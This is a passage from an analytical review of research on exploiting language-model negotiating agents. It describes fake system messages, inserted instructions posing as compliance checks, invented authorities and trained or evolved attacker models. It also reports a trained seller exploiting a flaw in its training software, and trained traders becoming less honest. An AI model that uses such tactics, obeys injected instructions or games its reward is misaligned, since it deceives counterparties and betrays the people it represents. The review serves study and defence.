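Huang and colleagues think the strategies worked because safety training covers only tactics that work on people. A language model first learns from human writing, which contains many accounts of people being fooled in ordinary ways. Developers then train it on human judgements about what is harmful, and human testers try the attacks they can think of. Hardly anyone involved would think of a buyer that uses neural-network mathematics to justify a low offer. A model with no learned response to such a story may respond helpfully and go along with it. The researchers compare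 this with image-recognition programs that confidently identify objects in images that look like random noise to people.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The main support is the observation that models handled anchoring, concessions and appeals to authority well, sometimes naming the tactic in their reasoning. Huang and colleagues give no loss rates for these familiar tactics. GPT-5 also avoided a loss in 99.5% of negotiations against the unusual ones, so a sample of 200 negotiations of each kind might contain one loss or none in either group.

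As with the attackers from the profit-driven search, repeating the same offer with different reasons would show how much the story matters. The buyer could demand a price of \$3 with no explanation, with a familiar explanation such as a spending limit set by its boss, and with the story about payment software. If the researchers are right, the strange story should cause the most losses. Losses are so rare that each version would need thousands of negotiations. The 1,000 baseline rounds can't be used for this comparison because nobody told that buyer to push for a price below the seller's cost.

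Many of the strange arguments are variations on familiar ones. One appeals to authority by inventing a treaty that caps coffee prices, and another creates urgency by inventing a climate emergency. The payment-software story resembles a buyer's ordinary claim that it can't afford a higher price. If such arguments work better than their plain versions, the strangeness may be responsible, but the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the familiar argument underneath.

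Huang and colleagues also did not test whether people would resist these arguments. They cite a case from the *Wall Street Journal* in which journalists got an AI system running a vending machine to give away snacks, partly by showing it fabricated official documents. They write that a human seller would have dismissed such attempts. That may be true of some of them, but forged documents fool people too. Having people play the seller in the coffee-bean game would be a better test.

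Qwen3-4B's results fit the simpler explanation that the model is easy to manipulate by almost any means. Fake credentials and invented popularity had already worked on a version of it in tests by Bansal and colleagues. Qwen3-4B's loss rate in the coffee-bean game was 34 times GPT-5's, and a weakness common to all safety training would not by itself produce such a large difference between models. A general ability to keep track of costs and instructions probably matters as well.

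Huang and colleagues are more convincing when they warn against relying on a list of forbidden tactics, since whoever writes the list will not think of everything. In this game, however, software that blocks any sale below \$4 per bean would prevent every loss-making deal, even if the seller didn't recognise the tactic. The buyer could still push the price down to \$4 and take the whole \$28.

### Tests on newer models

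Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026), the follow-up that Huang and colleagues had announced, came out five days after their post. It tests GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in negotiations over either the price of a product or the time of a meeting. The counterpart is always Gemini 3 Flash, and it always makes the first proposal.

In the price negotiations, the model under test is the buyer. Its score is the share of the available gain that it keeps, so in the earlier example with limits of 80 and 40, a price of 60 scores 0.5.

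Even against ordinary sellers, all four buyers scored at or near zero. They almost always reached a deal but gave the seller nearly all of the gain. The seller's opening price was always above the buyer's limit, which may have made any price just below that limit look like a success. Instructions to fight for the user's interests raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 and barely changed GPT-4.1's.

Microsoft Research then had the counterparts use manipulative strategies, some hand-written and others generated in the same whimsical style. The buyers sometimes refused to deal, but when they negotiated, they scored about as badly as before. The scores had almost no room to fall, so this doesn't show that the attacks were harmless. A price above the buyer's limit also counts as zero, so an attack that raised the price from 80 to 90 would make the buyer pay 10 more without changing its score.

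The meeting negotiations are more informative because the models started from better scores. The two sides have opposite preferences over meeting times. Under attack, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely refused to continue, and they accepted much worse times than they accepted from ordinary counterparts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more often.

These results support the earlier post's note that newer models, including GPT-5.4, have similar weaknesses. They do not test the safety-training explanation, because Microsoft Research discusses the hand-written and generated attacks together. It also gives no rate of loss-making deals to compare with GPT-5's 0.5%.

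The benchmark's software could help fill the gap left by the pooled rates. Its documentation, Microsoft's *Generating data*, lists several ways to assign generated strategies to negotiations, including choosing them at random or using a single strategy. Random assignment resembles the attackers behind the 0.5% figure, while using a single strategy resembles a counterpart that keeps using a strategy it has found to work.

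## Opponents trained or evolved against a fixed negotiator

The profit search and the Wikipedia method changed an attacker's instructions but not the model that followed them. Researchers can also train the attacker itself, evolve numerical settings that steer it, or have it learn about its opponent as it negotiates.

An attacker that earns more after training may have found a quirk of the model it practised against, or it may have become a better bargainer in general. One way to tell is to have it negotiate with a target it has never met. If $\hat{\phi}$ is the trained strategy and $\phi_0$ an ordinary one, the attacker's advantage against a target $\pi$ is

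$$A(\pi) = S_A(\hat{\phi}, \pi) - S_A(\phi_0, \pi).$$

The advantage an opponent gains over the target it trained against is a lower limit on how exploitable that target is. If the advantage disappears against new targets, it probably came from a quirk of the original one. If it persists, it could come from general negotiating skill or from a weakness that many models share, since developers train them on similar text in similar ways.

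### A buyer trained on its own profit

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer against a single seller. Both started as copies of Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, and training changed only the buyer. The two bargained over 802 products from a dataset of Amazon prices, and the researchers kept another 128 for testing.

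If the buyer has a budget $B$, the seller has a cost $C$ and they agree on a price $P$, the buyer's reward is

$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|},$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1. When a profitable deal is possible, this is the share of the available gain that the buyer keeps. Failing to agree earns 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the negotiation ends and it gets −1. When the budget is below the cost, every possible deal has a negative reward, so the buyer does best to leave. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same task and makes the choices behind the better ones more likely.

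Software also intercepts any reply that would take the seller below its cost. Liu and colleagues wanted the buyer to learn to bargain rather than to profit from a seller's mistakes. That makes sense for their purpose, but it means that however long the buyer trains, it can never discover a deal that loses the seller money, and accepting such a deal is the most serious weakness a seller can have.

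### Four phases of training

Before training, the buyer typically opened close to its budget, which left it little room to bargain. Its behaviour then changed in four phases:

1. In the first 12 training iterations, it learned to open much lower, and its reward rose.
2. From about iteration 12 to 20, its opening offers were so low that the seller often walked away. A few excellent deals made up for the many failures, so the average reward stayed flat.
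3. From 20 to 30, it opened slightly higher and reached more deals.
4. From 30 to 60, its opening offers fell again, but this time it still closed about 90% of the possible deals. The conversations also became longer.

One test product had a list price of \$70, and the buyer had \$56 to spend. The untrained buyer opened at \$50 and went straight to \$56 when the seller asked for \$60. The trained buyer opened at \$10, moved to \$25 and then \$30, and claimed it could go no higher. The seller accepted \$30.

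Liu and colleagues call the fourth phase "advanced persuasion", because low offers no longer drove the seller away. But the buyer may instead have learned how quickly to raise its offers. A seller that leaves after three offers of \$10 might well keep negotiating after offers of \$10, \$25 and \$30, whatever the buyer writes in its messages.

The next table compares the buyer before training, the buyer after training, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was the strongest of the untrained buyers. All three faced the original seller, on products the trained buyer had not seen.

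| Buyer | Mean reward | Deal rate | Share of the gain kept, deals only | Offers above budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.013 | 73.4% | 0.239 | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.839 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 0.438 | 0.0% |

On the range from 40 to 80, the trained buyer would pay about 46 on average and GPT-5.4 about 62. Some of the improvement over the untrained model has little to do with bargaining, because training nearly eliminated offers above budget, which had lowered the untrained model's average reward by about 0.10.

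### The trained buyer against other sellers

Liu and colleagues then tested the trained buyer against a GPT-5.4 seller, which had not been used in training. The trained buyer's mean reward fell to 0.408, but a GPT-5.4 buyer earned only 0.182 against the same seller. The trained buyer's advantage over a GPT-5.4 buyer was therefore 0.226 against the new seller, about 60% of its 0.364 advantage against the original one.

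The true figure may be lower, because the published results are inconsistent. They list 0.408 as both the trained buyer's mean reward with the new seller and its share of the gain in the deals it closed. Since it closed 75% of its deals, the second meaning would imply a mean reward of about 0.31. The same calculation gives about 0.17 for the GPT-5.4 buyer, which would reduce the trained buyer's advantage to 0.14, or about 40% of the original. Either way, the trained buyer learned something that works on more than one seller. The part of its advantage that did not carry over could reflect a quirk of the original seller, or GPT-5.4 could be harder to bargain down.

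The buyer also faced sellers instructed to beg for a higher price, insult the buyer or refuse nearly every offer. It earned 0.695, 0.499 and 0.117 against them, compared with 0.380, 0.126 and −0.001 for GPT-5.4. This is a weaker test of transfer because the researchers appear to have changed the seller's instructions but not its model.

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, several of the same researchers froze the trained buyer and trained a seller against three copies of it, each with a different budget. The seller could send only seven messages in total, so it had to find the buyer with the largest budget. It first learned not to sell below cost, then to close more deals, and finally to hold out for a high price while testing each buyer. In one example, it told buyers that it could not go below the list price of \$34.99, although its cost was \$18.75, and then sold for \$32.50.

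When it closed a deal, the seller trained to beat this buyer captured 70% of the difference between its cost and the list price, compared with 18% for an ordinary GPT-5.1 seller.

The follow-up study, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, included a test with "diverse" buyers, but all of them came from three late stages of the same training run. They may have bargained somewhat differently, though they probably shared most of their weaknesses, so the test provides less evidence about transfer than the word "diverse" suggests.

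### Sellers of different sizes

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's open Gemma 4 model as sellers of contracts with seven to ten terms. The sellers trained against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, but the main test used different buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, so it also measured transfer. Each seller scored between 0 and 1 for the terms it got, and −0.3 if the talks failed. Training also subtracted small penalties from the score for formatting errors and very long negotiations.

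This kind of training takes far more negotiations than a search over 60 prompts. Each seller played 128 per training step, so 56 steps took about 7,200 negotiations and 104 steps took about 13,300.

The results depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The table shows the gain after 104 steps at a standard rate and after 56 steps at triple that rate.

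| Model size, in billions of effective parameters | Untrained score | Gain, standard rate | Gain, tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.423 | +0.001 | +0.037 |
| 4.5 | 0.429 | +0.023 | +0.089 |
| 12 | 0.525 | +0.063 | +0.076 |
| 31 | 0.542 | +0.078 | +0.080 |

At the standard rate, larger models gained more and the smallest gained nothing. At triple that rate, the second-smallest model gained the most. The first column of gains therefore does not show that small models cannot learn to negotiate. Tabacof and Joglekar do not claim a general law, because they trained each seller only once and the two smaller models have a different internal design from the two larger ones.

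Larger sellers scored higher at both rates, and the untrained models rank in the same order. The trained 2.3-billion-parameter model scored 0.460, well below the untrained 12-billion-parameter model. This is evidence against generalizing the conclusion from the Amazon experiments that training matters more than size.

The larger sellers learned to name ambitious terms in their opening message. The 31-billion-parameter model did so in 26% of negotiations before training and 99.7% after training at the tripled rate. Its opening terms would have been worth 0.757 to it if accepted, and its final deals were worth 0.135 less. Ambitious openings cannot fully explain the gains, since the 4.5-billion-parameter model gained the most but named terms at the start in only 21% of negotiations.

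For the two largest models at the standard rate, around nine-tenths of the seller's gain came out of the buyer's share, so the contracts created almost no additional value. At the tripled rate, the buyer lost only about half of what the seller gained, so the combined value to both sides also rose.

Tabacof and Joglekar also trained a seller from the smallest model at ten times the standard rate, and its average score rose by 0.050. It scored 0.175 higher against GPT-5.6-Terra than against Claude Sonnet 5, compared with a difference of 0.03 to 0.08 for other sellers of that size. The training buyers were also GPT models, so the seller probably learned habits that work mainly on that family, but testing one buyer from each family is not enough to prove it.

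This seller also learned to exploit a flaw in the training software. It could accept the buyer's offer while attaching different terms, and the software would close the deal on the seller's terms. The testing software ignored the attached terms, but the seller still included them in 56% of the acceptances that closed a deal. An attacker rewarded only for profit will exploit flaws in the negotiation system as readily as its opponent's mistakes.

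### Profit, loss-making deals and honesty

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained attackers against opponents that could make losing deals. In each round of their game, the buyer and seller make offers at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, as a buyer or a seller against an untrained copy of itself. The reward was again the trained side's share of the available gain.

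The two training algorithms were GRPO and CISPO. The seller knew the buyer's limit, while the buyer knew only a range for the seller's. The table shows how training the seller changed the results. It gives prices and surpluses as fractions of the gap between the two limits.

| Change after training the seller | GRPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|
| Price in completed deals | +0.35 | +0.47 |
| Seller's surplus | +0.31 | +0.18 |
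| Buyer's surplus | −0.51 | −0.66 |
| Deal rate, in percentage points | −13 | −28 |
| Seller's honesty, on a scale from 0 to 4 | −0.44 | −0.72 |

The seller trained with CISPO hurt the buyer more but gained less itself, probably because it lost more deals. Its average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, and the buyer's mean surplus fell from 0.63 to −0.03.

The buyer took these losses because it offered more than its limit. The price is the midpoint of the two offers, and the buyer's offer is the higher one, so the price can exceed the buyer's limit only if the buyer's offer does. As in the coffee-bean game, software that enforced the limit would have prevented the losses.

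The sellers did not need elaborate arguments. In one example, a seller with a limit of \$4.52 offered a bag of salt to a buyer with a limit of \$6.17, and two untrained copies of the model agreed on \$5.84. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a single model to play both sides. Two copies of it opened with nearly the same bland remarks about a fair price as the untrained copies, but the seller asked for \$7.00 and the buyer paid \$6.50. The offers changed much more than the words, which is another reason to doubt that persuasion explains the fourth phase of the Amazon buyer's training.

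Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how honest a party was about its own limit in each conversation. A score of 0 means an outright lie, and 2 means keeping quiet without misleading the other side. Buyers became less honest too, by about 0.35 points, although the researchers never rewarded deception directly.

Part of this drop in honesty may reflect greedier offers rather than more false statements. The judge saw both limits and all the offers, and calling a price "fair" is more misleading when the price is extreme. Profit and dishonesty also did not always move together. Changing how CISPO scaled its rewards for the buyer halved the drop in honesty, from 0.36 to 0.18, but shrank the price reduction only from 0.46 to 0.40.

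Untrained models already made misleading claims, and training made this habit worse. In the same game, five untrained models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty when they knew the other side's limit and the other side did not know theirs. Their misleading claims did not help them, since the less informed side usually got the better price.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested their trained models only against the original Qwen3-8B or against themselves. The losses therefore show a serious weakness in that model, but they don't show whether the same sellers could push a stronger buyer past its limit.

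### Evolving a sequence of emotions

A second approach leaves the model unchanged and evolves a small set of numbers that control its behavior. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used this method to find which emotions a buyer should express and in what order.

Each policy has three parts. The first is a planned sequence drawn from seven emotional states: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. The second is a seven-by-seven table of the probabilities of moving between states, which might give a 30% chance of going from sadness to anger on the next turn. The third is a pair of numbers that set how random the choices are at first and how quickly the randomness declines. The buyer's model then writes its message in the chosen emotion.

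The method starts with a population of random policies and has each one negotiate. A policy that reaches a deal gets the fitness score

$$\alpha \times \frac{\text{saving, as a share of the seller's opening price}}{\text{number of rounds}},$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant, and a policy that fails to reach one gets zero. Policies with higher scores are more likely to become parents. Their offspring combine settings from two parents, with some random changes, and the best policies survive unchanged. The main experiments ran for five generations.

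The score divides savings by the number of rounds, which rewards speed so strongly that evolution may not select the most profitable policy. Saving 20% in two rounds scores 10, while saving 45% in six rounds scores 7.5. When Long and colleagues subtracted a penalty for rounds instead, the buyer saved slightly more, 40.5% compared with 39.4%, but took 7.5 rounds compared with 5.8.

The experiment compared the evolved buyers with buyers that had no emotional instructions and buyers that expressed one emotion throughout. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each played both buyer and seller, giving nine pairings, which were tested on 20 products. The evolved buyers saved the most in all nine pairings and reached a deal almost every time. Buyers that were always angry or sad often got better prices than buyers without instructions, but they failed to reach a deal more often. Buyers that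 were always happy did worse on price.

With GPT-5-mini as the seller, the buyer's saving rose from 11.4% after one generation to 41.7% after five, then levelled off at 40.1% after ten. Negotiations also shortened from 9.5 rounds to 6.0 and then 5.5.

Sellers may still have made money despite these savings. In one example, a seller lists a chandelier for \$120 and has a cost of \$45.47. A saving of 41.7% would reduce the price to about \$70, and the seller would lose money only if the saving exceeded 62%. The seller was also easy to exploit, because its instructions advised it to accept or meet halfway once the two prices were within \$10 of each other.

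It is unclear what the evolved buyers learned. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the evolved buyers with buyers that change emotion at random, so variety alone might account for some of the gain. The low saving after one generation is only indirect evidence that the choice of emotions matters. Long and colleagues also do not report testing the policies on different products from those used to evolve them, so the winners' scores may partly reflect luck.

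The method found a successful policy against each of the three sellers, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had defended its price best against the ordinary buyers. This is evidence that several models share a weakness, but it doesn't test whether a policy evolved against one seller would work unchanged on another.

### Learning about an opponent during play

A supplier that negotiates repeatedly with the same agent can also look for a best response as it goes. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted smooth fictitious play, a method from game theory, to do this without any training.

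In fictitious play, a player counts its opponent's past moves and chooses the best reply to that record. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors has played rock six times, paper twice and scissors twice, the best reply is paper. Smooth fictitious play adds randomness so that the player does not become predictable. In simple games, this guarantees that the player's average result approaches that of the best single strategy in hindsight. If the opponent's strategy never changes, the player's average result approaches that of the best response to it.

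Counting does not work in a conversation, because an opponent rarely sends exactly the same message twice. The method of Liu and colleagues uses a second language model to imitate the opponent. On each turn, the process is as follows:

1. The second model reads the earlier negotiations and summarises how the opponent tends to behave.
2. The agent thinks of five strategies and writes a possible reply for each.
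3. The agent simulates the rest of the negotiation for each reply, with the second model playing the opponent. When this model is unsure what the opponent would do, it predicts something favourable to the agent, which encourages the agent to try ambitious moves.
4. The agent sends the reply that earned the most in simulation.

The quality of the choice depends on how well the second model imitates the opponent. Liu and colleagues prove that a strategy that is best against the imitation falls short of the true best response by at most

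$$\sum_{h} \epsilon_h,$$

where $\epsilon_h$ is the imitation's largest error on the opponent's turn $h$, measured as a difference between probabilities, and the highest possible reward is 1. If the opponent has five turns and the error is never above 0.05, the agent loses at most 0.25. The agent could lose more in practice, because it compares only five replies and not every possible message.

In the main price game, the seller's cost was 43 and the buyer's budget was 63. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could also remember earlier negotiations. When two copies of this model played 20 negotiations with access to their past conversations, their results mostly stayed about the same. An agent using the new method improved more than agents using any alternative tested, including longer reasoning without a separate model of the opponent.

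Some models improved on their ordinary play much more than others. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 3.0 as a buyer and 2.8 as a seller, Qwen3 gained 10.0 and 18.5, and Llama 3.3 gained 4.8 and 14.7. Liu and colleagues do not give the unit, but it is unlikely to be dollars per negotiation, because Qwen3's gain as a seller would then be almost the entire surplus of 20. For Claude as a seller, a simpler version that samples replies without brainstorming strategies did just as well.

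A buyer using the method still did well when the researchers changed the seller's cost before every negotiation, so it must have learned how the seller behaves rather than memorised a good price. That knowledge is more useful to a real supplier than a price that works for only one item.

Transfer means something different for this method because the agent is supposed to behave differently with each opponent. Liu and colleagues prove that no single strategy in their games is best against everyone. For example, one seller could give a large discount only to buyers who mention a particular word, and whatever a buyer says, another seller could require a different word. They also tried seven fixed personalities, such as cunning, desperate and fair-minded, and none was consistently the best. The Amazon buyer may therefore do well against many sellers and still miss much of what a particular seller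 would concede.

The main attraction for a supplier is that the agent does its trial and error in simulation, so it needs only records of past business. It may not need a copy of the target's model. In the tests where both sides ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Liu and colleagues deliberately used a smaller model, Flash-Lite, to imitate the opponent, and the agent still improved.

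## Which tactics the searches found, and why they differ

The searches found very different tactics for beating a language-model negotiator, such as being friendly, refusing to change an offer, inventing a rule or opening with an absurdly low price. The table compares them.

| Search | What it could vary | What it rewarded | Targets | What did well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament | Prompts written by people | Value claimed, value created, satisfaction and speed | 196 rival prompts in the final, all on GPT-4o-mini | Warmth, private preparation, a fake system message that drew out planned offers |
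| Smithline and colleagues' pool | Choice among ready-made strategies | Own payoff | Nine language-model variants | An extreme demand that never moved |
| Wang and colleagues' profit search | The attacker's prompt | The attacker's surplus | GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B and four Chinese models | False rules, fake officials, anchoring, invented limits, probing |
| Huang and colleagues' Wikipedia method | The article behind each strategy | Nothing | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-4B | Invented treaties, emergencies and technical limits |
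| Liu and colleagues' Amazon buyer | The buyer model itself | The buyer's share of the gain | Qwen3-30B, with software enforcing its cost limit | Very low openings, gradual raises |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues' trained traders | The trader model itself | The trader's share of the gain | Untrained Qwen3-8B | More extreme offers, less honest talk |
| Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers | The seller model itself | The contract terms won | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini | Ambitious opening terms |
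| Long and colleagues' evolved buyer | The order of emotions | Savings divided by rounds | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Changing emotions |

Extreme offers appear in most rows, whatever method produced them. Fake system instructions appear in only two, the tournament and the profit search.

### Rewards and starting material

Warm agents succeeded in the tournament partly because its scoring counted joint value and satisfaction, while the profit search counted only the attacker's surplus. But warm agents also claimed more value for themselves because they lost fewer deals, so a score based only on an agent's own value would have favoured them too.

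A bigger difference is how often talks failed. About a third did in the tournament's final round. Wang and colleagues' attackers already averaged about half the surplus in ultimatum bargaining before the search began, so probably few of their talks failed, and the search had to find better terms rather than ways to close more deals.

The warmth result is also an average across many prompts, whereas the profit search looked for the single best one. The two searches look more alike near the top of the tournament's ranking for value claimed, since Inject+Voss got there with a fake system message. Both searches also turned up agents that asked questions. Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of the transcripts found that agents with more dominant prompts asked more direct questions (a correlation of 0.31). In the profit search, some buyers repeatedly asked how low the seller could go.

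A model rewarded only for profit does not necessarily learn to pose as an official. The Amazon buyer and Miceli-Barone and colleagues' traders were also rewarded only for their own gains, but they mainly learned to make more extreme offers. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already shows sometimes, so a buyer that never poses as an auditor can't earn a reward for doing so. The Amazon buyer also had less to gain from trickery, because software blocked any sale below the seller's cost. The profit search used a procedure borrowed from jailbreaking, which may have biased it towards fake instructions from the start.

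Long and colleagues give a similar explanation for the psychological pressure and mild deception in their experiments. They argue that an optimiser often finds such tactics more easily than truthful, cooperative bargaining, and that a score based only on payoff does not penalise them. If so, a short search may favour deception even when a longer one would find an honest strategy with an equally high payoff.

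The starting material matters even more in the Wikipedia method, because no feedback removed weak ideas. An article on Aboriginal Australians led to a story about a seller stranded by rising seas, and one on neural networks led to the payment-software story. In another strategy, the buyer claims a random number generator sets its price. That story is very different from the payment-software one, but both use the same bargaining move, in which the buyer says it cannot pay more.

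### Why authority failed in one search and survived in another

Huang and colleagues report that models resisted appeals to authority, yet many of the tactics from the profit search involve invented officials.

One likely reason is that "authority" covers both claims about the world, such as a buyer citing a regulation, and orders to the model, such as a buyer posing as the system running the negotiation. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested both kinds of message on the same 17 open models. The models negotiated refunds, bills, rents and sales for imaginary people against a scripted counterpart that used a different tactic in each version of a situation.

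A negotiation counted as a success if the agent committed no breach and either reached a permitted deal or made no deal when none was possible. Breaches included accepting terms beyond the person's limit, acting without the required permission and revealing private information. Against a cooperative counterpart, the models succeeded 38% of the time. The table shows changes from that rate in percentage points.

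| Counterpart's tactic | Success rate | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction inserted into its message | −12 | +16 |
| False final offer | −9 | +3 |
| Very low opening and slow concessions | −7 | +6 |
| Pretext for requesting private information | −3 | +4 |
| False deadline | 0 | +1 |
| Invented legal or policy limit | +1 | 0 |

Inserted instructions did the most damage on average, while invented limits and false deadlines had no clear effect. The counterpart made concessions on the same schedule in all three cases, so the difference must come from the counterpart's wording. Some of the inserted instructions looked official, including a fake automated compliance check that requested a passport number.

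This supports the distinction between a claim and an order, but the comparison is not quite fair. The inserted instructions asked directly for breaches, such as revealing identity details. An invented limit targets the price, and a model that believed it and accepted a poor but permitted deal would still count as successful. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that ordinary appeals to authority leave prices unchanged. The profit search also produced a fictitious price index, and the Wikipedia method produced a fictitious treaty. Both are ordinary claims about the world.

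The two searches had no target model in common, which could explain some of the disagreement. In Bansal and colleagues' market, where "authority" meant fake awards and certificates, these claims mostly failed against the strongest models but worked on two small ones. Liu's results also vary between models. A false final offer cut Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 59% to 23%, while an inserted instruction cut it only to 39%. The instruction did more harm to Gemma-4-12B, cutting its success rate from 71% to 38%, compared with 56% for the false final offer. Wang and colleagues do not break down their tactics by target, so fake officials may have worked well on GPT-OSS-120B and hardly at all on GPT-5.2.

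The profit search could also refine its wording. Suppose that only one authority prompt in 50 works. Someone who tries a few will probably conclude that the tactic fails, but a search that tries 60 has about a 70% chance of finding at least one that works:

$$1 - 0.98^{60} \approx 0.70.$$

The search can then keep that prompt's wording and improve on it. Both observations could therefore be correct, because authority could fail in most versions but work in a few carefully selected ones.

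The explanation based on the difference between a claim and an order has the most direct evidence, but the other two explanations are compatible with it. A cleaner test would give the same models the same offer and the same demand for a low price, attributing the demand to a regulator in one version and to the negotiation software in another.

### Four weaknesses and a check on the numbers

The tactics exploit four weaknesses. Simple software could block some of the resulting losses by calculating the target's surplus from the firm's own figures before every acceptance and refusing any deal where the surplus is negative. The other side's arguments could not affect this check because the software would never read their messages.

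Such a check helps most when a target accepts or makes offers without calculating, as the buyer in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' work did when it offered more than its limit. In the Michigan game, the check would also have to compare each offer with the discounted value of the outside option. A contract with many terms is harder to protect because someone must first value every term.

The check only partly protects a target that mistakes a counterpart's message for an instruction. It would block a 95–5 split however official the message looked, but it would not stop the target from revealing its plans. Liu tested a similar guard on Qwen3.5-9B. Deals beyond the person's limit fell from 4% of negotiations to zero, and unauthorised steps fell from 12% to 2%. But the model still revealed private information in 57% of negotiations, compared with 54% without the guard.

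An agent that discloses its limit can end up with a poor deal that still passes the check. Once the agent disclosed its limit, Liu's scripted counterpart offered exactly that amount and refused to improve on it. Liu tested the effect by adding one disclosing sentence to the agent's first message. Two models' share of the achievable surplus fell by about 30 percentage points, counting only cases where they reached a deal either way and had not already disclosed the limit themselves. Many language models would exploit the information less aggressively, but Inject+Voss did much the same when it took the whole \$80 surplus on the chair.

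Instructions can help with this weakness. Liu also gave Qwen3.5-9B a checklist of duties that included treating any instruction from the counterpart as untrusted. The model then obeyed 20% of the inserted instructions, compared with 46% to 57% in three runs without the checklist. But its overall success rate stayed the same, because it kept making other mistakes.

A third weakness is that targets believe claims they cannot check, such as a rival offer, an empty budget or an official price index. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had a judge model rate credulity from 0 to 4, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. Five untrained models scored between 2.25 and 2.69 when only the other side knew both limits. They were slightly trusting, but the better-informed side still usually got the worse price, so credulity doesn't always cost a target money.

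When it does, the check stops only the damage below the target's limit. A buyer could invent a rival offer of 41, and a seller with a cost of 40 could match it and still pass the check. The check is even less useful in the first-price auction, because a bidder persuaded to bid zero never risks a loss. A false formula for the surplus is easier to deal with, because the software would use the correct one from the target's own instructions.

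The check does least to address the tendency to yield to an immovable offer. The Michigan study's rigid program did not rely on false claims, and its demands could succeed while leaving the other side better off than with no deal. In Liu's benchmark, companies that claimed an offer was final always had a supervisor or another route to a better one, but the models asked for it in only 56% of cases. A rule that prompts the agent to ask would help there, but not against a program that really cannot move.

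In ultimatum bargaining, an attacker facing a perfect check could still take the entire surplus. The check would remove more than half of the search's gain against GPT-OSS-120B, but perhaps only about a tenth of its gain against Kimi-K2. A firm could protect more of its surplus by demanding a profit of at least 10 on every deal, but it would then lose every profitable sale to a buyer who couldn't pay at least 10 above the firm's cost.

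### Tactics that need the target to suspect a test

Some of the lies that the profit search found are about the experiment itself. Going by the descriptions and examples that Wang and colleagues print, six of the 21 groups of messages openly present the negotiation as an evaluation or benchmark, and every game has at least one such group. These messages offer credit for agreeing quickly, threaten penalties for haggling or assign the target a role in a supposed trial run. They make sense only if the target might treat the negotiation as a test.

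However, the same trick can take a form that suits real trade. In the chip rental, one attacker posed as an evaluation system and another as a procurement office with an approved price range. Both eventually demanded a price of 18 for a rental that cost the seller 40. A supplier would need only the second version, and real marketplaces send compliance notices. Wang and colleagues don't report which version earned more, so it is unclear how much less the attack would earn without posing as an evaluation system.

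Liu's benchmark is better evidence that fake instructions can work outside an abstract game. Its agents represented named people, with documents and personal details, and dealt with insurers, landlords and hospitals. They still obeyed between 5% and 57% of the inserted instructions, depending on the model. The situations were artificial, though, and the 17 models tested did not include the leading commercial ones.

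Some of the whimsical strategies may also depend on the target treating the negotiation as a test, even though they never mention one. One of Huang and colleagues' strategies treats the coffee beans as hostages and the payment as a ransom. A seller model could reasonably infer from such a message that the negotiation is a game, and may go along with it because nothing seems to be at stake. If so, loss rates should fall when the seller's instructions describe a real company and its accounts. The forged documents in the vending-machine case are more worrying, because they worked on a system that was giving away real snacks.

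Anchoring, probing and immovable demands do not depend on a test setting, and suppliers already use them on people. It is less clear whether false claims about a technical fault, such as the one about lost commitments in the shared-project game, depend on one. A real trading platform could have such a fault, but an agent that gets platform notices through a separate channel could safely ignore a fault notice in a supplier's message.

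## Do exploitability rankings agree with average-deal rankings?

A firm choosing a model to negotiate for it will usually compare how well the candidates do against ordinary counterparts. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business-school students on cases from an MBA negotiation course. But the best average negotiators may not be the hardest to exploit. The profit search allows a rough check, because Wang and colleagues recorded how much an attacker earned from the same six targets before and after they optimised the attacker.

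### Six targets ranked before and after the search

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For $n$ models without ties, where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

The table works this out for ultimatum bargaining. Rank 1 is the target that gave its attacker the lowest average surplus.

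| Target | Rank before search | Rank after search | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 | 6 | −4 | 16 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 34, so

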